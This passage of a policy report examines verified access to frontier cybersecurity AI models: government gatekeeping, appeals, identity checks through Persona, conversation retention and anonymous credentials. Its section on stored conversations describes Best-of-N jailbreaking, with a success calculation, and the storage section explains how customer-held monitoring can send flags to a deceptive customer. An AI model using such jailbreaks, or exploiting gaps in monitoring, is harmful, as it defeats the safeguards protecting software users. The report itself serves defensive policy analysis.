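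Credits help people who meet the conditions but can't afford the usage, though they don't help a volunteer maintainer who lives where Daybreak is unavailable.

OpenAI also allows approved partners to build its models into products and services for their own clients, and Anthropic is working with security vendors to do the same with Mythos 5. A small business can then benefit from a leading model without going through vetting. This may further disadvantage independent testers, because their clients can now buy from a vendor that has the stronger model.

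### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026, the US government overruled the companies' decisions about access. Days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline for Americans as well as foreign nationals. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic was complying with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's summary describes the directive more broadly, as an export control order to suspend all access.

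A ban on foreign nationals makes citizenship more important than anything the companies verify. It would exclude a foreign engineer who has the right employer, certificates and security key. Citizenship is poor evidence of intent, although a government may have other reasons to restrict exports, such as keeping a capability from rival states.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to the October 2026 Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

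Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. It did not name them. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." People can now use GPT-5.6 Sol without approval, with standard safeguards.

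Accounts differ on how much the government still decides. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials could choose who gets a model first without approving its release.

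The list of favored companies became known as the "trusted partner" program. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America, because members can use the most advanced models before the public. As the headline suggests, companies did not know how the program worked. By contrast, applicants refused by Anthropic can at least read its conditions.

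The government also reviews advanced models for up to 30 days before release, under an executive order that Trump signed in June. Developers take part voluntarily. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). If so, someone who can't get approval for a leading model could still use one of these.

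The White House finalized the review framework that month but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. The preview largely left out open-source developers, and a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. The same month, according to Stan's (2026) *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House sought to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute could test them.

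This had changed little by December. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers a meeting between the administration's AI task force and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An external auditor might make the process more accountable, but auditing only the companies would not reveal how officials choose trusted partners. Congress had passed none of the three main bills to regulate advanced models by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

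Anthropic is more open about the government's role in Specialized Access, where it states that it reviews applications together with US officials. The government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out, so its help could make approval better evidence of the applicant's intent. But Anthropic's rules don't specify which agency is involved, what it checks or whether it can veto an application. A foreign power company that wants this tier has to let US officials take part in the decision.

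### What a refused user can do

Five remedies would make these decisions easier to understand or challenge. The companies offer some of them:

| Remedy | Anthropic's cybersecurity program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in detail for Red Team Access | Broad factors, plus detailed account-security rules for individuals |
| Reasons for refusal | Not promised | Support cannot give details of the checks |
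| Appeal | No appeal in the current program rules, but reapplication after seven days | No override, and another attempt only if the page offers one |
| Independent accreditation | Counts as evidence for testing firms | No published list |
| Recognition of another company's approval | No published route | No published route |

The trusted partner program has no published equivalent of any of these.

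For people who haven't applied yet, published criteria are the most useful remedy because they show what evidence to collect. They also let outsiders judge whether the conditions make sense. Criteria can be detailed without making approval automatic, as Anthropic's list shows.

Explaining a rejection is harder, since an attacker who learns which check failed can prepare better for the next attempt. But many reasons are harmless to reveal, such as an expired passport, an unsupported region or an application from the wrong account. OpenAI already tells individuals when their plan or security key is the problem. A company could also disclose other simple faults without revealing when it suspects fraud.

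In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and linked to an appeal form. The program's current rules omit that section. Reapplying helps someone who left out a document, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reconsider a mistaken decision when the evidence is the same. People who fail only the identity check can still ask for help through a separate form.

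An appeal also has to be more accurate than the first decision, because attackers make up a larger share of refused applicants than of all applicants. Suppose that 9,900 honest people and 100 attackers apply, and that the company refuses 5% of the honest people and 90% of the attackers. It would refuse 495 honest people and 90 attackers. Most of those refused are honest, which is a good argument for hearing their appeals, but about 15% are attackers, compared with 1% of all applicants.

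If an appeal then admits 396 of the honest people and 9 of the attackers, 2.2% of those it admits are attackers. That may be acceptable for malware analysis. If everyone sends the same number of requests, and the tolerated share is 0.5%, as in the earlier calculation, the appeal could admit only one of the 90 attackers. Appeals therefore suit the lower tiers best, where most individuals apply and a wrong approval does less harm. In the higher tiers, a company would need new evidence before it reversed a refusal.

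Independent accreditation plays a limited role, since Anthropic accepts accreditations from bodies such as CREST, which certifies security testers and testing firms. This gives some influence to organizations that don't sell AI models, although Anthropic still makes the final decision. Certified testers who apply alone don't benefit, because no certificate qualifies an individual for Red Team Access. Biologists have no comparable route into OpenAI's program.

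If the companies accepted each other's approvals, the researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI refused would have had access to both programs. But so would an attacker who deceived the more lenient company. The companies could instead agree to accept the same independent certificates while still deciding on each applicant separately. A tester would then collect the evidence only once, and a wrong approval at one company would not bind the other.

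## What verification costs in privacy

Verification reduces an applicant's privacy in two ways. An outside firm collects a copy of the applicant's ID and a picture of their face, and the AI company can connect a real name to the questions the approved account asks. A company can reduce one of these losses without affecting the other. For example, it could delete a passport scan but keep the conversations, or store no conversations but still have access to the scan.

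### The identity file

Persona, the firm that checks documents for Anthropic and OpenAI, collects and holds Anthropic applicants' IDs and selfies. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but it can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and for how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and that nobody outside the arrangement receives it except in response to valid legal process.

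Anthropic does not publish how long it keeps verification data, and CyberInsider reports that the company's privacy policy sets no limit for identity documents, selfies, videos or facial geometry templates, which describe the shape of a face in numbers. These templates are especially sensitive because people can change a leaked password but not their face. PPC Land reports that the European Union has stricter rules for biometric data and that an Illinois law also covers face templates.

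The published terms have become vaguer. In an earlier version, Anthropic let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, but said Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic set. The current version allows unnamed "fraud prevention partners" to use the data for verification and fraud prevention, and omits the statement about deletion. The underlying contract may not have changed.

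OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives no retention period either. The best available figure comes from *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), which publishes a security researcher's correspondence with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. Song wrote that OpenAI's limit is one year and that Persona lets no customer keep data for more than three years. Biometric Update reports that each ID can verify only one organization with OpenAI every 90 days, so OpenAI or Persona must keep some record of the ID for at least that long.

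In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer objects that OpenAI can retrieve users' ID data through Persona's API. Anthropic says publicly that it has similar access, and a company could hardly review a disputed identity check without that access.

### The exposed Persona code

On February 16, 2026, Celeste and two other researchers reported that anyone could download 2,456 files of Persona's code from a test website. The site had published source maps, which turn compressed browser code back into readable form.

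The researchers found 269 kinds of check in the code. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that these include comparing faces with watchlists, screening for politically exposed persons (people in or close to public office), and looking for "adverse media", or bad press, in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (Malwarebytes, 2026) adds that Persona can also collect device fingerprints and look for "suspicious entities" in selfies.

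This is evidence of what Persona's software can do, not of what it did to any particular applicant. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes that the test site held no customer data and had never had a federal customer. An engineer set it up on February 4, and Persona took it down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report. Harris admits that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test sites. Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks, and it tells users that the business requesting a check decides what to require.

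The researchers also found a web address containing "openai-watchlistdb". Public certificate records showed that it had been active since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. Celeste asked whether OpenAI was using a private watchlist. Others claimed online that Persona was reporting OpenAI's users to the US government. The test site's name, Onyx, added to the suspicion because it was also the name of a surveillance tool that US immigration authorities had bought.

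Song confirmed that Persona ran a screening service for OpenAI, but said it only compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists. According to him, the service stores nothing and has no code for processing faces, and Persona sends none of OpenAI's data to the US or Canadian agencies that collect financial-crime reports. He said the engineer had named the site after a Pokémon. Celeste could confirm from outside that the service existed, but not what it did with the data. Song's description covers only the sanctions screening, so an applicant for Daybreak cannot learn from it which checks Persona runs on their passport and selfie.

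Even simple screening can cause trouble for honest people. Song wrote that more than 99% of matches with watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons are false, and that 20 watchlist entries cause over 40% of all false matches among Persona's customers. Someone whose details resemble one of those entries may be falsely matched at one company after another.

A 2025 breach is better evidence than the Persona code that keeping identity files at all is dangerous. Hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord. Gioino reports that Discord blamed 5CA, an outside contractor, and said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Anthropic leaves its users' identity images on Persona's platform, which reduces the number of copies a contractor could lose. This doesn't protect the images if someone breaks into Persona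 itself or steals an appeal reviewer's login.

### Why companies store conversations

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 versions has a 92% chance of at least one success. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it would miss the pattern.

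Zero data retention prevents this kind of monitoring, at least in its usual form. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts to its Mythos-class models, and their answers, for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Automated systems scan the stored data. Anthropic's staff can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

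Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. A defender's exploit work is more likely than ordinary programming to trigger a flag, so the people these access programs are meant to help may have their data kept the longest.

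The Cyber Verification Program extends data retention to more models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Mythos and Fable, so a business can normally use Opus and Sonnet with zero data retention if its agreement allows that. A security team that joins the program has to accept retention for its work on Opus and Sonnet too, unless it has an exemption. Anthropic also requires human review of flags by default. Amazon Bedrock doesn't support this yet, so only customers with an exemption can use the program there.

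Anthropic's exemption lets eligible organizations use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until a replacement is ready. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these organizations' requests.

### Storage that the customer controls

Both companies are building systems that look for patterns without giving their own staff access to the conversations. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets a business keep the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and sends any flags to the customer.

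OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls it Private Safety Processing. The content stays with the customer, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form without having the keys. The two systems differ in who learns about a problem:

| Arrangement | Who holds stored content | Who can review a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
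| Zero data retention | Nobody at the AI company | Nobody can reread the conversation there |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer's own staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The customer sees the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its type and severity |

Sending flags to the customer works well against a dishonest employee or a thief using the customer's login, because the customer wants to stop them. But if the customer deceived the AI company during vetting, the flag goes to the attacker. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how much Anthropic itself learns from a flag.

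OpenAI can act on an alert even if the customer does nothing, but it can't check whether the alert is correct unless the customer chooses to share the content. A malware laboratory and a criminal group might both trigger an alert of the same type and severity. Without the content, OpenAI has to judge the alert mainly by what it knows about the customer, so it depends even more on its original vetting.

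OpenAI's promise has one exception. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review and reporting, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

These systems are for businesses. OpenAI planned to start rolling its system out in September, while Anthropic's program rules still describe Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a future option. An independent researcher who gets Defense Access through a Pro plan can't use Anthropic's system. Anthropic stores chats on individual plans and removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify the user.

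### What the records could reveal

Identity checks make it easier to connect a person with everything they ask. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits for Anthropic. This tracking helps Anthropic trace attackers, but it also makes a leak worse for everyone else. But paid accounts already include billing details, so verification often strengthens an existing link to a name.

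For a security researcher, the most sensitive record may be an unpublished vulnerability. A researcher who asks a model to confirm a flaw may send it the affected code, a description of the problem and a way to exploit it. Until the maker publishes a patch, anyone who steals that conversation can attack the software's users. The researcher may also have promised the maker or a client not to share the details.

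Verification can also expose a journalist's source. Suppose an employee of a spyware company asks a model whether a file proves that their employer broke the law, before contacting a reporter. If the account is verified, a stored copy of that request could connect the employee's legal name to the leaked file. If the reporter makes the request instead, the record would contain the reporter's name, but the file and date might still help an investigator identify the source.

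Companies worry about exposing their code and their clients' secrets. According to CX Today, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers reviewed the new retention rules. Many of the businesses Anthropic consulted said that rules limit who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents, so any human reviewer would have to be one of their own employees. These businesses might be unable to use a model that retains their data, even if they trust Anthropic's security.

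Courts and governments could also demand the records. An investigator who obtained the identity file from Persona and the conversations from Anthropic could match a passport to a list of questions. With customer-held storage, Anthropic would have no conversations to hand over. The investigator would have to go to the customer, who would probably learn of the demand. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts.

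Individuals may have less protection than businesses. In *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, the consulting firm Tech Jack Solutions interprets Anthropic's policy as allowing it to give conversations to police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. The policy covers Pro and Max accounts, which individual applicants commonly use, but not business accounts. Rejected applicants may also leave an identity file behind without getting any access. Celeste asked Persona whether police could obtain rejected applicants' data, but the published emails contain no answer.

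### Proving a qualification without giving a name

An AI company may be able to confirm that someone is a certified tester without learning their name. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which let a person prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to proving that an account belongs to a real person, not an AI. It notes that people could combine such a credential with proof of other facts, such as where they went to college.

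A version for security testers could work as follows:

1. The tester shows an ID and a certificate to a professional body, which acts as the issuer.
2. The tester's device creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the device, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of certified testers' keys.
3. When the tester applies for access, the AI company asks for proof of certification. The device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that its private key matches some key on the list but not which one.
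4. The device also combines the private key with the AI company's name to compute a code called a nullifier, and proves that it used the same key. The tester always gets the same code at this company and a different one at every other company.
5. The company stores the nullifier as a pseudonym and attaches an access tier to it.

The company now knows that the pseudonym belongs to a certified tester, and it can refuse a second account with the same nullifier. It can't calculate the private key from the nullifier. If it compares records with another company, the tester's two nullifiers don't match, so the companies can't tell that they share a user. The issuer doesn't learn where the tester uses the credential.

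The issuer still handles documents, so users have to trust it with their identity file at least briefly. But it can record only which ID numbers have been used, and not which key each person received. A later paper, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), focuses on how to balance security, usability and trust for users of such credentials. It describes a system that combines zero-knowledge proofs with iris scans. The system hides users' identities from websites but requires them to give an issuer very sensitive biometric data.

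Anonymity also depends on how many people could have given the same proof. Suppose 10,000 testers are on the list. If the company also asks for proof of country, and 2% of them live in the tester's country, 200 people remain. If it also asks for proof of specialty, and 5% of those 200 specialize in power systems as the tester does, only 10 remain. A payment card, a network address or a client's name in the code could identify the tester anyway.

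### What anonymity does to tracing and revocation

A pseudonym still allows much of the monitoring that AI companies want. All the tester's requests at one company carry the same nullifier, so the company can look for patterns across them. It can also ban the nullifier, which stops the tester from returning with the same credential. But someone with credentials from five issuers could return four times unless the issuers cooperate to find duplicates.

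A more private design uses unlinkable tokens. The issuer gives the tester a batch of single-use tokens, one for each session. The company can check that each token is genuine but can't tell whether two came from the same person. This would protect a source better, but it would also hide the Best-of-N attack if the attacker spread the attempts across many sessions.

The issuer may need to cancel a credential, for instance when a tester loses their certificate or a thief copies the private key. If the issuer has kept no link between people and keys, it doesn't know which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so a lost or stolen credential soon stops working. The issuer can also keep an encrypted record of which public key belongs to whom, and use it to put the right key on a revocation list. The tester's device can then no longer prove that its credential is valid.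 The zero-knowledge proof still hides which key a tester used, so this record doesn't reveal what anyone did with the model.

These methods restore the ability to revoke a credential but not to trace its holder. If a pseudonymous tester uses a model to attack a hospital, the AI company can close the account but can't give the police a name from the credential. It also can't tell the professional body whose certificate to withdraw, or warn other AI companies about the same person. Lending a credential becomes safer for the tester too, who risks losing access but not being publicly identified. Anonymous credentials therefore lack much of the deterrence that supporters of verified access count on.

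A compromise is to attach the tester's name in encrypted form and give the key to an independent party, which would decrypt the name only under a court order. This makes tracing possible again in serious cases, but the tester's privacy then depends on that party and on the courts. The arrangement would not meet the standard set by Adler and colleagues, who want users to remain untraceable even if the issuer and the companies work together.

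For low-risk security work, a pseudonymous credential may be a reasonable compromise, because the company can still limit each person to one account and ban those who misuse it. Pseudonymous credentials work poorly for the highest tiers, where companies rely on knowing which organization is responsible, and where much of the evidence they ask for, such as published research or a client reference, identifies the applicant.

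Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an anonymous credential among the ways to qualify for its programs, and no other AI company appears to use one for this purpose. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation on their paper. They and their coauthors suggest building such credentials on digital driver's licenses, which Anthropic currently rejects as proof of identity.
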